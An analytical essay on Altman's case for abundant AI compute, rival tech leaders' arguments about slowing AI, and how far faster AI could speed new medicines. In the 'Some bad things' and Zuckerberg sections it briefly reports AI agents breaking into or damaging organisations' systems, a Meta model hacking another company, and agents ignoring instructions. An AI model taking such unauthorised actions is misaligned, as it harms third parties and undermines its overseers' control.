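Altman writes that to get AI to as many people as possible, society must make computing cheap and abundant, which takes "lots of energy and chips". He adds that if society builds too little infrastructure, AI will be a scarce resource that "wars get fought over" and mostly a tool for the rich.

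Early in the essay, more computing power makes AI better, because developers use it to train stronger models. Later, when Altman warns about the rich, it makes AI cheaper, because companies use it to run models for their customers. He doesn't separate the two effects, so readers can easily take the case for cheap access as a case for stronger models.

The case for more computing power is sound as an argument about access, because it rests on ordinary supply and demand. Altman said at a BlackRock summit, according to Moneywise, that if OpenAI can't build enough computing to meet demand, it either "can't sell it or the price gets really high". But the argument would hold equally well if every developer stopped at today's best model, since more data centres would still lower the price of using it. A stronger model could even make access worse for a time. If it needs ten times as much computing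 per answer, the same chips can serve only a tenth as many requests. The pacing rule in Gan's analysis that reserves most of a developer's computing for customers would support wide access rather well while considerably slowing the development of stronger models.

The warning about wars is weaker. Producing more of a scarce resource helps if countries would fight over it because they need it, but if they want chips to be ahead of a rival, doubling everyone's supply does not change the rivalry.

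### What would make it an argument for speed

To get from cheap computing to a fast frontier, Altman needs a further premise, and there are several he could use.

Altman could argue that the benefits require stronger models. This is plausible for "the discovery of all of physics", which is on his list, but much less plausible for an AI tutor that can explain fractions in Swahili. The question of pass-through applies here too.

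Altman could argue that frontier work makes AI cheap. In *Three Observations*, he estimates that the price of a given level of AI falls about tenfold every year. Some of the savings probably come from techniques that researchers find while building stronger models, so slowing that work might also slow the price cuts. But a company can also look for savings without training a stronger model, and Altman doesn't say how much of the price drop depends on frontier work.

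The third possibility, which seems the most realistic, is that investors will pay for data centres only if they expect stronger models. But this is hard to reconcile with the claim that OpenAI may be unable to meet demand, since unmet demand for existing models is also a good reason to build data centres.

Altman used none of these arguments when the podcaster Theo Von asked him in July 2025 whether AI development should slow down. He instead made the separate argument about rivals. Fortune (2025) reports that he described a race and said that if OpenAI didn't move quickly, someone else would, perhaps someone less careful about the consequences for society.

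*The Gentle Singularity* contains a reason to go slower. Altman suggests that the best path might be to solve alignment first and then make superintelligence cheap and widely available. By that reasoning, a developer that has not solved alignment cannot yet cite wide access as a reason to build superintelligence, though it could still argue for cheap access to weaker AI.

Making AI cheap while keeping frontier development slow is also difficult in practice, because a company can buy chips to serve customers and later use them to train a stronger model. Building more computing power therefore makes faster frontier development possible, even if nobody intended it, unless a rule governs how developers use the chips.

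### The case for ever more investment

In *Three Observations*, Altman puts the case for spending in terms closer to an investor's. The intelligence of a model, he says, roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. With resources *R*, intelligence *I* and logarithms to base 10 for simplicity,

*I* = log₁₀ *R*,

so each further step in intelligence takes ten times the resources of the step before. Taken alone, this is discouraging. If each step doubled the economic value of AI, ten times the money would buy twice the value, which may be worth it once or twice but not for long. For spending to keep growing like this, each step has to multiply the value by something like ten or more.

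Altman's third observation is that the value of steadily increasing intelligence is "super-exponential in nature", and he concludes that he sees no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop in the near future. He supports the first observation with scaling laws (measured relations between a model's resources and its performance) and the second with falling prices, but he offers no evidence for the third, on which his conclusion depends.

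The promise for 2035 may come from the second observation. If the price of AI fell tenfold every year for ten years, it would fall by a factor of ten billion, slightly more than the number of people alive. So if a person could afford AI equal to one human mind in 2025, the same money would buy the equivalent of all human minds in 2035. The price would have to keep falling at that rate for the whole decade, but the example Altman gives covers about a year and a half.

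*Abundant Intelligence* presents the same case as a dilemma. Altman writes that 10 gigawatts of computing might find a cure for cancer or might tutor every student on earth, and that nobody wants to choose, "so let's go build". (A gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.) He gives no reason for the figure of 10, and he assumes that a lack of computing is what limits both projects. A new cancer drug would still need laboratory work and trials, and schools might already be able to use existing models. The choice would also be much easier once his factory was producing a gigawatt a week, because the second project would then wait only about ten weeks, although he expects it to take years to reach that rate.

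A week after the essay, OpenAI put its chips to another use when it launched Sora, an app for making and sharing AI videos. In early October Altman wrote on the same blog that people were generating far more video than expected, often for tiny audiences, and that OpenAI would "have to somehow make money" from it. Selling entertainment can help fund other work, and in 2024 he had said that paid products would help OpenAI offer a free service to billions. But if computing power goes to the products that bring in revenue, building more of it doesn't guarantee cancer research a larger share.

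### What the timing shows

OpenAI came to need far more money over these years. When the 2021 essay came out, Microsoft had announced a $1 billion investment in OpenAI and was supplying its computing power. On 2 October 2024, nine days after *The Intelligence Age*, OpenAI announced that it had raised $6.6 billion. In January 2025 it announced Stargate, a plan to invest $500 billion in US data centres over four years, and *Three Observations* followed 19 days later. A funding round of up to $40 billion, led by the Japanese investor SoftBank, came ten weeks before *The Gentle Singularity*. The day before *Abundant Intelligence*, the chipmaker Nvidia said it intended to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI as the company installed at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems, the amount of computing power that Altman thought might be enough to cure cancer.

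The closeness of Altman's essays to OpenAI's deals may mean little. heise online's *OpenAI boss predicts "age of intelligence"* noted that Altman gave no specific reason for publishing when he did. Investors negotiate a round of several billion dollars over weeks or months, so most had probably decided before the 2024 essay appeared. OpenAI also announced so many deals in 2024 and 2025 that almost any essay would have appeared close to one.

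Altman's and OpenAI's own writings are better evidence than the dates. In *Abundant Intelligence*, Altman promises news about partners and financing, and calls more computing "the literal key to increasing revenue". The essay is, by his own description, at least partly commercial positioning. TechRadar's *Sam Altman’s vision for AI is huge* treats his posts in general as a guide to the next phase of OpenAI's expansion.

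Within two months of publication, OpenAI was using *The Intelligence Age* for advocacy. OpenAI (2024) cited it in the notes to an infrastructure blueprint, in which the company asked for new public authority and funding for power lines, data links and pipelines. In another blueprint, published the same month as *Abundant Intelligence*, OpenAI (2025) added that authoritarian governments can build quickly by simply ordering it. OpenAI needs governments because money alone doesn't produce electricity. Moneywise reports that large transformers, which took 7 to 14 months to arrive before 2020, can now take four years. In October 2025, Altman discussed energy as the binding constraint on Conversations with Tyler (*Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, 2025).

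Altman also shortened his timeline. In 2021 he expected AI to make scientific discoveries some time after 2031, but by June 2025 he expected novel insights in 2026. ChatGPT and GPT-4 had come out in between, so he had good reason to change his mind, and the new date has held up. His change of remedy is harder to explain by new evidence, because these models didn't make it less likely that owners would gain at the expense of workers. *Three Observations* still warns that the balance between capital and labour could "easily get messed up", and raises the idea of giving everyone on earth a "compute budget". OpenAI returned to public policy in April 2026 with *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment dismissed it as "comms work to provide cover for regulatory nihilism" (quoted in Fortune, 2026).

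### "Some bad things"

On 4 October 2026, Politico's newsletter and podcast *Decoded* published an interview in which Altman explained how OpenAI differs from Anthropic. He said the world should "accept some bad things happening for the benefits of this technology" and for people "having the agency". According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI CEO Says AI’s Benefits Are Worth ‘Bad Things Happening’* (2026), Altman was rejecting the idea that a single laboratory should hold powerful AI, prevent all misuse and hand out the benefits. He would not accept that arrangement even if it meant no major hacks and no scams, because he thinks people will do "orders of magnitude" more good than harm with AI. He did not extend this tolerance to "really catastrophic" risks, including a serious loss of control.

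So the remark was mainly a defence of wide access and light regulation, not of speed. Altman had recently agreed with Amodei that the most advanced development should slow down. Eight weeks later, according to *We Did Warn You* (therandomarchivist, 2026), he and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how intelligent AI may become relative to people.

Many people were still appalled. Common Dreams' *'Freaking Insane'* (2026) quotes the pollster Adam Carlson, who objected that Altman hadn't specified which bad things he meant. Cybernews' *Sam Altman's AI harms remark draws fierce backlash* reports that Senator Bernie Sanders asked whether they included mass surveillance or the loss of tens of millions of jobs, and that Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois said the choice was not Altman's to make. Sanders also listed mass extinction, which Altman had ruled out. But Pritzker's objection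 stands even if Altman is right about the total benefits and harms, because the person who loses her savings to a scam may not be the one who gets the new medicine.

Altman's comparison of totals is also no guide to how much regulation to have. Suppose AI does 1,000 units of good and 10 of harm. A rule that prevents half the harm but also 0.1 percent of the good avoids 5 units of harm and loses 1 unit of good, so it is worth having even though the good is 100 times the harm. Altman compared his approach with a world without misuse, but most proposed rules are far more modest.

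The line between tolerable and catastrophic harm is also unclear in practice. According to Dnews' *Ο Σαμ Άλτμαν επιμένει να πάρουμε το ρίσκο με την Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, OpenAI had disclosed only the week before that agents built on its platform had broken into or damaged the systems of more than 100 organisations. None of this was a catastrophe, but agents acting without authorisation are a small-scale version of the loss of control Altman says he would not accept.

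### Who would share in the abundance

Two days after *The Intelligence Age* appeared, Axios' *Altman's hazy AI utopia* (2024) noted its "distribution problems". Fast Company Middle East said AI was more likely to concentrate intelligence among the few with the resources and skill to use it. Altman's answer of more chips and energy helps people who can't afford AI but does little for those who can't use it well. It may also hurt people whose work AI can do, because cheaper AI pushes their wages down further. Altman himself expects the price of land to rise, perhaps dramatically, so a person could have an excellent AI doctor for almost nothing and still be unable to pay the rent.

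Building AI also costs bystanders money. Altman says he wants to make intelligence "too cheap to meter", a phrase he concedes "didn't quite work" for the energy industry. Gizmodo responds that AI companies have driven up energy costs across the United States, although they have begun to agree to pay.

Some economists and political thinkers worry more about power than about prices. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) accepts that AI might create a world of superabundance and freedom, but examines an unlikely and much worse outcome in which AI concentrates the global economy and breaks democratic institutions. In *These Parchment Barriers*, Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, explains how that could happen. Rulers have always needed soldiers to fight, officials to administer and workers to tax, which gave ordinary people bargaining power. A state with autonomous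 weapons, automated offices and revenue from data centres might need none of them. Ball thinks no amount of scientific progress or growth would make up for losing that power. His argument is a problem for the 2021 fund as well as for cheap computing, because citizens without bargaining power might be unable to secure their dividend.

Ball develops the point in *The Silent Consensus*, an essay adapted from a lecture he gave at Harvard on 22 October 2026. OpenAI published it on its website with a note that the views are his own. He says the technology industry has plenty of positive visions of technology, from flying cars to fusion, but lacks one of institutions: "how is this all going to work?" He imagines a company whose AI does the research, negotiates the contracts and allocates the capital better than people can. If human managers only slow the company down, its owners and their competitors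 have a strong reason to step aside. The "silent consensus" is the usually unspoken assumption that this will happen everywhere and that people will no longer be in charge.

Altman's essays discuss institutions more than Ball's complaint might suggest. The American Equity Fund is an institution, with tax rates, a phase-in and a proposed constitutional amendment to stop voters from raising their own payments. But it deals with income, and Ball is asking who would make the decisions. The Harvard Salient's *Dean Ball and the “Human Chauvinism” Trap of AI* criticises Ball's own answer. It says he would restrict information about AI to a trusted few and perhaps nationalise the industry, and objects that this could create a government-run monopoly. If the Salient has understood him correctly, his remedy is close to the arrangement Altman had called "a completely unacceptable trade-off" earlier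 that month.

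## Hassabis, Zuckerberg, Musk and Andreessen on the cost of delay

Altman leaves his readers to connect cheap, abundant AI with rapid progress at the frontier. The investor Marc Andreessen states the connection outright, arguing that slowing AI down kills people. Demis Hassabis, Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk have made similarly large promises, but none of them describes the harm of delay as bluntly, and Hassabis and Musk have both supported a slowdown.

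### Andreessen's manifesto

Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), funds AI companies but does not run a frontier developer. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Andreessen (2023) writes that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives". He calls deaths "a form of murder" if an AI could have prevented them but was kept from existing. He gives deaths from car crashes, pandemics and wartime friendly fire as examples of those AI can prevent.

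He also promises that cheap intelligence and cheap energy will make all physical goods "as cheap as pencils", and that the world's population could easily grow to 50 billion, but he gives no dates. He therefore advocates accelerationism, which he defines as deliberately driving technological development forward. He wants to abandon the precautionary principle, the idea that people should hold back a possibly dangerous technology until there is good evidence that it is safe. He claims that a campaign to demoralise society has gone by names including "existential risk" and "trust and safety".

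Andreessen's firm profits when the companies in its funds grow, and it has since invested in Musk's xAI. In a possible answer to suspicions of self-interest, Andreessen's manifesto cites an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that the creators of a technology keep only about 2 percent of the value it produces. Andreessen concludes that innovation is philanthropic by a ratio of 50 to 1. But 2 percent of an enormous sum is still a good reason for an investor to want AI built fast. The estimate also covers only gains, and if AI caused a disaster, people outside the industry would bear most of the harm too.

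### Is delay a form of murder?

Fortune (2023) responded to the murder claim by asking whether anyone was seriously calling for slower AI in science and medicine. It also asked about the lives that AI might end. The pause letter of March 2023 did not cover narrow scientific tools, but a halt to general models could still delay discoveries that require them.

Andreessen's claim that *any* deceleration costs lives is too strong. To call something murder, one has to be able to say who died and what killed them. Suppose a government delays a model by six months, and a woman later dies of pancreatic cancer. To blame the delay, one would need to know that the model would have led to a treatment, that nobody else would have found it as soon, that it would have passed its trials, and that hospitals would have been ready to provide it. If each step has an even chance given the ones before it, the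 probability that the delay deprived her of the treatment is one in 16, or about 6 percent. The probability may be even lower for some of Andreessen's own examples. Self-driving cars run largely on specialised systems, so delaying a frontier model might not postpone them at all.

Murder also generally requires intent to kill, or extreme indifference to whether people die. An official who delays a model because it might help someone build a biological weapon is trying to save lives.

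Andreessen could answer that stopping a rescuer is worse than failing to rescue. A man who holds back a lifeguard while a swimmer drowns is partly to blame for the death. That is true, but the lifeguard is already known to be able to swim and to be no danger to anyone else, while a new AI model may be delayed to find out whether it is safe.

The comparison also leaves out any lives that caution might save. If blocking a life-saving AI is murder, then rushing out an AI that kills people should be murder too, but Andreessen applies the word only to those who slow AI down.

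The best reply on his behalf is that governments regularly count expected deaths without knowing who will die. Regulators rightly do this when they set limits on soot from power stations. Likewise, an uncertain chain of causes reduces the expected number of deaths, but not to zero. If the cancer treatment would save 200,000 lives a year and every step in the chain held, a six-month delay would lead to 100,000 deaths. With a one in 16 chance that every step holds, the expected number is 6,250, which is a serious objection to a six-month delay.

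This reply saves the claim that delay can lead to deaths, but anyone who counts expected deaths also has to count those that delay might prevent. About 8 billion people are alive, so a delay that lowered the chance of a catastrophe killing everyone by just one in a million would prevent 8,000 deaths in expectation, more than the treatment would. But nobody can measure a change that small, so supporters of delay could use the same calculation to defend almost any delay, and a delay that let a more careless developer take the lead might even increase the risk. Both sides, including those who call delay "murder", need evidence about the actual policy.

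### Hassabis: the end of disease, and a slower route to it

Hassabis co-founded DeepMind and shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold. CBS News reported in April 2025 that he thought the end of disease could be within reach in the next decade. He also said AI could bring "radical abundance", meaning an end to scarcity, and might cut the time needed to design a drug from about ten years to months or even weeks.

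His own wording after the interview was more careful. ETV Bharat's *AI Could Cure All Diseases In 10 Years* reproduces a post in which he says AI could help to "perhaps one day even solve all disease", without saying when. In February 2026 he told Fortune (2026) that the world would be in a "new golden era of discovery" in 10 to 15 years. That claim is more modest, since such an era could still leave many diseases uncured.

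Hassabis does not treat these benefits as a reason to hurry. He told the Guardian in August 2025 that if he had had his way, AI would have stayed in the laboratory for longer and researchers would have done more things like AlphaFold, perhaps even cured cancer. His view is almost the opposite of Andreessen's, because it suggests the race to release general-purpose products took effort away from the work most likely to save lives. AlphaFold is good evidence that a narrow tool can be very useful to science. But chatbots have brought in money and computing power that a purely scientific project might never have had, and scientists now use the general models too, so it's hard to know whether his approach would have led to more cures by now.

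In July 2026, Hassabis proposed rules under which developers would share new models with a US standards body 30 days before launch, and the frontier companies could coordinate a "slowdown" if major risks came to light, according to Semafor's *DeepMind’s Hassabis calls for AI government oversight*. The 30 days alone would delay any benefit by at most a month. In September, he wrote that Amodei's pacing essay "points towards the right path forward", according to The Tribune's *Direction is correct*.

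Hassabis stands to gain from optimism about medicine because he founded Isomorphic Labs, a drug company that grew out of AlphaFold. His interview with Fortune covered whether its first cancer drugs could enter clinical trials in 2026. He also depends on Google. TIME's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military* points out that human-level AI will require computing power that only a few giant companies have, which gives Google leverage over him. His preference for going slower may therefore affect Google's schedule less than his position suggests.

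### Zuckerberg: each company can slow itself down

Zuckerberg's letter *Personal Superintelligence* (Meta, 30 July 2025) is mostly about what AI could do for individuals. He promises everyone a superintelligence that helps them reach their goals, make things and be a better friend, and he thinks this will matter more than material abundance. He calls the rest of the decade "the decisive period" for choosing between AI that empowers people and AI that replaces them. He does not argue against slowing down, and he says Meta will have to be careful about which models it releases openly.

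The letter reads mainly as commercial positioning. Zuckerberg predicts that people's main computing devices will be glasses that see what the wearer sees and hear what the wearer hears, and Meta sells such glasses. Windows Central's *Zuckerberg's latest AI pitch isn't about replacing you* notes that he published the letter hours before the company's earnings call.

A year later, in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, dated 10 August 2026, Zuckerberg recalls that he and his wife, Priscilla Chan, set out to help scientists cure or prevent all diseases this century, and says he now expects this "much sooner". He also makes a separate argument about rivals, warning that any policy that slows American model releases, "even by a month", could put American leadership at risk.

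Zuckerberg comes closer to arguing from benefits when he discusses biological weapons. He writes that the long-run answer to risks from scientific discovery is "to accelerate scientific progress, not slow it down". This works if defences improve as quickly as threats, which is doubtful for a new disease that can spread in weeks when a vaccine takes months. He seems aware of the problem, because he also asks for controls on dangerous materials and faster approval of treatments. Governments could do both without speeding up frontier AI.

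In September 2026 Zuckerberg rejected Amodei's call for a coordinated slowdown. *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) places him closer to Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, who has said AI companies should "run as fast as they can". But Zuckerberg said each company should go as slowly as safety requires. *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls* (Mathur, 2026) summarises his reasons: customers don't want agents that ignore their instructions, and companies are liable for harm. Zuckerberg added that Meta had delayed its Muse model for several months without asking anyone else to wait.

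Muse shows that a company will sometimes accept a delay on its own. But in August Zuckerberg had called even a two-month lead over competitors "incredibly valuable", which is why a company might want its competitors to slow down at the same time.

Liability also gives too little protection against the worst accidents, because a company can't lose more than it has. Suppose a company worth $2 trillion has a model with a 1 percent chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, but the company's expected loss is at most $20 billion. If making the model safe would take a delay costing $50 billion, releasing it without the delay benefits the company but leaves everyone else worse off. Zuckerberg's incentives work much better for ordinary failures, such as an agent that books the wrong flight. Some harms also fall on people who never chose the product. Chan and Ortutay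 (2026) report in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* that his August essay came days after a Meta model hacked another company.

ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026) quotes Zuckerberg urging companies to commit "the significant majority of compute" to serving people and not to "racing towards recursive self-improvement", in which AI does more and more of the work of building its successors. This sounds like the AI Futures Project's pacing rule, which also reserves most compute for customers, but that rule leaves at most 5 percent for building stronger models, and Zuckerberg sets no such cap. If Meta kept self-improvement at 30 percent of its computing power and tripled the total, that work would get three times as much as before. In the August essay, he proposes building enough computing power to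 stay competitive in self-improvement while still giving most of it to users.

Advertising pays for much of this. PPC Land notes that the August essay never mentions advertising, which brought Meta $59.36 billion in a single quarter.

### Musk: abundance and a speed limit

Musk's promise is mainly about work and income. In November 2023 he told Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, that AI would eventually be able to do every job and that people would have a "universal high income" rather than a basic one. In September 2025 his car company Tesla made "sustainable abundance" the theme of its fourth master plan, which relies heavily on self-driving vehicles and humanoid robots. Two months later he predicted that work would be optional within 10 to 20 years.

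He has not explained how the income would reach people, whereas Altman's 2021 proposal at least specified a tax rate. Robots could make goods very cheaply, but someone without wages still could not buy them without owning part of the robots or receiving a share of what they produced.

Musk has nevertheless twice supported going slower. He signed the 2023 pause letter, then announced xAI four months later. In September 2026 he quickly agreed with Amodei's call for a slowdown, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. Three days after Amodei's essay, Fortune reported in a headline that Musk was living in a trailer to oversee "xAI's biggest expansion yet". This isn't necessarily hypocritical, because a company can want a limit on everyone and still expand while there is none, and it can use new data centres to serve customers. But Musk gave up nothing by agreeing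 with Amodei, so his agreement is weak evidence of what he would give up to slow frontier development.

Musk also gains if people believe in the abundance. Tesla plans to sell the robots, and in November 2025 its shareholders approved a pay award for him that depends partly on delivering a million of them.

### The four positions compared

The table starts with the person who ties benefits to speed most directly.

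| Speaker | Promise | Date | Policy | Interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andreessen | Fewer deaths from many common causes; nearly free goods | None | Accelerate AI and abandon the precautionary principle | His firm invests in AI companies |
| Zuckerberg | Superintelligence for everyone; all disease cured or prevented | Superintelligence in "the next few years"; disease "much sooner" than 2100 | Wide access, no delay to US releases, no coordinated slowdown | Meta's advertising, AI agents and glasses |
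| Hassabis | Radical abundance; the end of disease | Perhaps about 2035 for disease; a golden era of discovery by 2036 to 2041 | A standards body, and a coordinated slowdown if major risks appear | Google's AI products and Isomorphic's drugs |
| Musk | Sustainable abundance; universal high income | Optional work between 2035 and 2045 | None drawn from the promise; he supports pacing because of the risks | Tesla's robots and xAI's models |

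Hassabis gives the earliest date for ending disease, yet he is more willing to slow down than Andreessen or Zuckerberg. He and Zuckerberg disagree mostly about whether companies will be careful enough without an agreement, so a better estimate of how many diseases AI could cure would not settle their disagreement.

Commercial interest doesn't predict their positions very well either. A limit on the most advanced models could help both Meta and xAI catch up with OpenAI and Anthropic, but Musk supported such a limit and Zuckerberg opposed it.

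## Would faster AI bring new medicines sooner?

Amodei, Hassabis and Zuckerberg all promise an end to most or all disease, and medicine is the field where delaying AI could most clearly lead to more deaths. A stronger model could shorten the search for a drug. But testing a drug on people usually takes longer than finding it, and Amodei and his critics disagree about how much AI could speed up the tests.

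### From target to patient

Researchers usually start with a target, a molecule in the body (most often a protein) that seems to drive a disease. They look for a drug that acts on it, test the best candidates in cells and animals, and then test one in people. According to the review *AI in Drug Discovery*, getting from a target to the first human trial often takes 3 to 6 years. For the later stages, AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026) repeats figures from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines.

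| Stage | Purpose | Usual time | Share that moves on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery and animal tests | Find a target and a molecule that acts on it safely in animals | 3 to 6 years | Very few molecules |
| Phase 1, 20 to 100 people | Check safety and find a dose | Several months | About 70 percent |
| Phase 2, up to several hundred patients | Look for a benefit and for side effects | Several months to 2 years | About 33 percent |
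| Phase 3, 300 to 3,000 patients | Compare the drug with the alternative | 1 to 4 years | 25 to 30 percent |
| Review | Decide on approval | Roughly 6 to 12 months | Most |

On these figures, only 6 or 7 of every 100 drugs that enter trials reach review. Teslo puts the overall success rate at about 10 percent. For cancer drugs, *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites a success rate below 5 percent and an average of 10.8 years for the three phases.

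Doctors must then prescribe the drug and someone must pay for it. Amodei argues that this last step is less of a problem in medicine than elsewhere, because drugs that work generally get used.

### Ten times faster discovery

Suppose a drug takes 12 years, of which discovery and animal tests take 4 and trials and review take 8. If AI makes the first part ten times as fast, the total becomes

4/10 + 8 = 8.4 years,

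a speed-up of 12/8.4, or about 1.4. Even instant discovery would leave 8 years, a speed-up of 1.5. The example is generous to AI, since animals take time to respond to a drug no matter who designed it.

Amodei gets a far larger speed-up because he expects trials of very good drugs to take about a year. The total would then be 1.4 years, nearly nine times as fast as before. Shorter trials account for 7 of the 10.6 years saved, so his prediction about medicine depends largely on them.

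The length of trials also matters for his September 2026 estimate of 5 to 10 years for curing most major diseases. If a drug takes 8.4 years from the start of trials to approval, it would have to enter trials by about April 2028 to be approved by September 2036. To be approved by September 2031, it would have had to enter them in 2023. So unless trials get much shorter, models that arrive after early 2028 can contribute very little to cures within his period.

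The example also shows how much a delay in AI would delay a drug. Suppose human researchers could find the drug in 4 years with existing methods, or in 0.4 years with a stronger model. If the model arrives a year late, they find the drug in 1.4 years instead of 0.4, so the patient waits a full year longer (a pass-through of 100 percent). But if the model is more than 3.6 years away, the researchers will finish first without it, and delaying the model further does not delay the drug. This limit does not apply to drugs that only a stronger model could find, and nobody knows what share of future medicines those are.

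### More candidates, and a queue for trials

AI could also help by supplying better drug candidates or more of them. If 100 drugs enter trials each year and 10 percent succeed, patients get 10 new medicines a year. Doubling either the success rate or the number of drugs entering trials would give them 20, but no single medicine would arrive sooner.

People with a particular disease may still get their first effective treatment sooner. If each candidate drug has a 10 percent chance of working and researchers test them one after another, they may go through ten or more, at several years each, before one works. If they test 22 at once, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.9²², or about 90 percent, after a single round of trials. If each has a 20 percent chance, 11 candidates are enough. This supports Amodei's point about running research in parallel, but it assumes that the candidates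 fail for unrelated reasons. If all 22 act on the same target and that target does not cause the disease, they will all fail.

Trials also need patients, staff and money. Suppose 300 candidate drugs are waiting for trials, hospitals can start 100 trials a year, and researchers normally find 100 new candidates a year. If a slowdown stopped new discoveries for one year, hospitals would still start 100 trials, and the queue would shrink to 200. Discoveries would have to stop for more than three years before hospitals had fewer candidates than they could test.

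The candidates might be worse, though. Say 30 of the missing drugs would have gone to the front of the queue, each with a 20 percent chance of success rather than 10 percent. The year's trials would then have produced 13 medicines instead of 10. The delay means three fewer medicines from that year's trials, which is a real loss but much smaller than 13.

Some evidence suggests that money for trials is scarce. Teslo reports that a Phase 3 osteoporosis trial costs $500 million to $1 billion, and that only two osteoporosis drugs remain in late-stage development, even though such drugs have an unusually high success rate. But the number of trials that can be funded isn't fixed, because an outstanding candidate attracts new money. The Japanese company Takeda paid $4 billion for one psoriasis pill, zasocitinib, according to BioSpace's *Takeda’s AI-designed pill bests BMS’ Sotyktu in head-to-head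 psoriasis trial*. A long shortage of good candidates could therefore reduce the number of trials.

### How AI-designed drugs have done

No drug that AI discovered or designed had full FDA approval as of October 2026, according to AIAIAI.FYI. Rentosertib, from Insilico Medicine, is the best evidence so far that AI can find both a new target and a drug for it. It treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, an often fatal scarring of the lungs. Insilico's software identified a protein called TNIK as the target, then generated molecules to block it.

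The company's paper, *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*, reports that it took about 18 months to go from finding the target to choosing a candidate. That is fast, but the usual figure of 3 to 6 years covers the time up to the first human trial, a later step, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

After a Phase 1 trial in 78 healthy volunteers, Insilico ran a randomised trial in China, with results in 2025. According to *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline*, 71 adults took a placebo or one of three doses for 12 weeks while continuing their standard medicines. The trial mainly tested safety. Rare side effects included liver damage, diarrhoea and low potassium.

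The researchers also measured how much air patients could force out after a deep breath. *The Shared Pathological Niche in Pulmonary Fibrosis* reports that this volume rose by 98.4 mL in the group on the highest dose and fell by 20.3 mL on placebo. A difference of about 119 mL is encouraging in a disease that normally gets worse. But each group had only about 18 people, so a few unusual patients could have changed the result considerably. Twelve weeks is also too short to show whether patients live longer. Insilico planned a similar trial of 60 adults in the United States, and a large Phase 3 trial would have to follow.

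*The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine* summarises a count by Jayatunga and colleagues, who found 75 drugs from AI-focused companies that had entered trials since 2015. Of those with results, 21 of 24 succeeded in Phase 1 and 4 of 10 in Phase 2. These samples are small, so the 95 percent confidence intervals for the success rates are wide, at 69 to 96 percent in Phase 1 and 17 to 69 percent in Phase 2.

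*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* offers a natural explanation for the pattern, if it is real. Phase 1 mostly tests whether a molecule behaves well in the body, and AI seems good at designing molecules that do. Phase 2 tests whether acting on the target helps patients, and AI-designed drugs have done about as well as others at that stage. Bender and colleagues, cited in *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*, doubt even that AI is good at designing well-behaved molecules, because most AI programmes have worked on well-understood biology and chemistry, where safety problems are less likely anyway.

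If AI raised the Phase 1 success rate from 70 to 87.5 percent and left the later rates unchanged, the same number of candidates would yield a quarter more medicines. That gain would be worthwhile, but far smaller than tenfold.

Some AI drug programmes have also failed. *AI in Drug Discovery* lists a drug from Recursion that showed limited efficacy and an Exscientia programme that the company stopped after a competitor's data looked poor. *Artificial Intelligence in Small-Molecule Drug Discovery* reports that DSP-1181, another early AI-designed drug, never went beyond Phase 1 despite a good safety record. These cases are a reason to distrust forecasts that assume faster design will bring earlier cures, though they don't show that AI is useless, since most ordinary drugs fail too.

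Zasocitinib has got the furthest. Takeda says about 70 percent of patients in the drug's two main Phase 3 trials had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks. BioSpace reports that in a separate trial against a rival pill, more than 35 percent of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin, over 2.5 times the rate on the rival. The FDA is due to decide on approval by mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026). Approval would be only partly a success for AI, because Nimbus, which discovered the drug, combined machine learning with physics-based simulation, according to AIAIAI.FYI.

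### Isomorphic's first trial

Hassabis said in 2025 that Isomorphic Labs would have AI-designed drugs in clinical trials by the end of that year. In January 2026 he moved the date to the end of 2026, according to CNA's *Google-backed Isomorphic Labs delays clinical trial timeline* (2026). The Pharma Letter's *Isomorphic Labs*, written after the company raised $2.1 billion in May, reports that the company had not yet given any of its drugs to a person. On 17 November Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced another $5 billion in funding, some of it from Andreessen's firm. Hassabis said the money would help drive the company's first programmes "towards clinical trials".

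Isomorphic launched in November 2021, so even if it meets the new date, it will have taken about five years to reach its first human trial, which is within the usual 3 to 6 years. The comparison is a little unfair, because the company had to build its design software first and can reuse it for later drugs. But it also had Google's backing, the inventors of AlphaFold and a lot of money, and it still did not reach trials early. Hassabis' claim that AI could cut drug design to months or even weeks may still come true for the design step alone.

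### The disputed enzyme

Amodei thinks progress depends less on individual drugs than on new tools for biology, such as CRISPR. On 23 September 2026 his company, Anthropic, said it might have found such a tool. *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) credits the discovery to Claude "with only high-level direction from our scientists".

*Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, describes a search across 1.9 billion groups of related proteins for unusual reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, 950 AI agents spent 21 hours on the search, picked out 3,500 enzymes and narrowed them down to the 20 most interesting. One agent noticed a pattern of repeated DNA next to the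 gene for an odd-looking enzyme. Anthropic says such an analysis can take an experienced scientist weeks or months.

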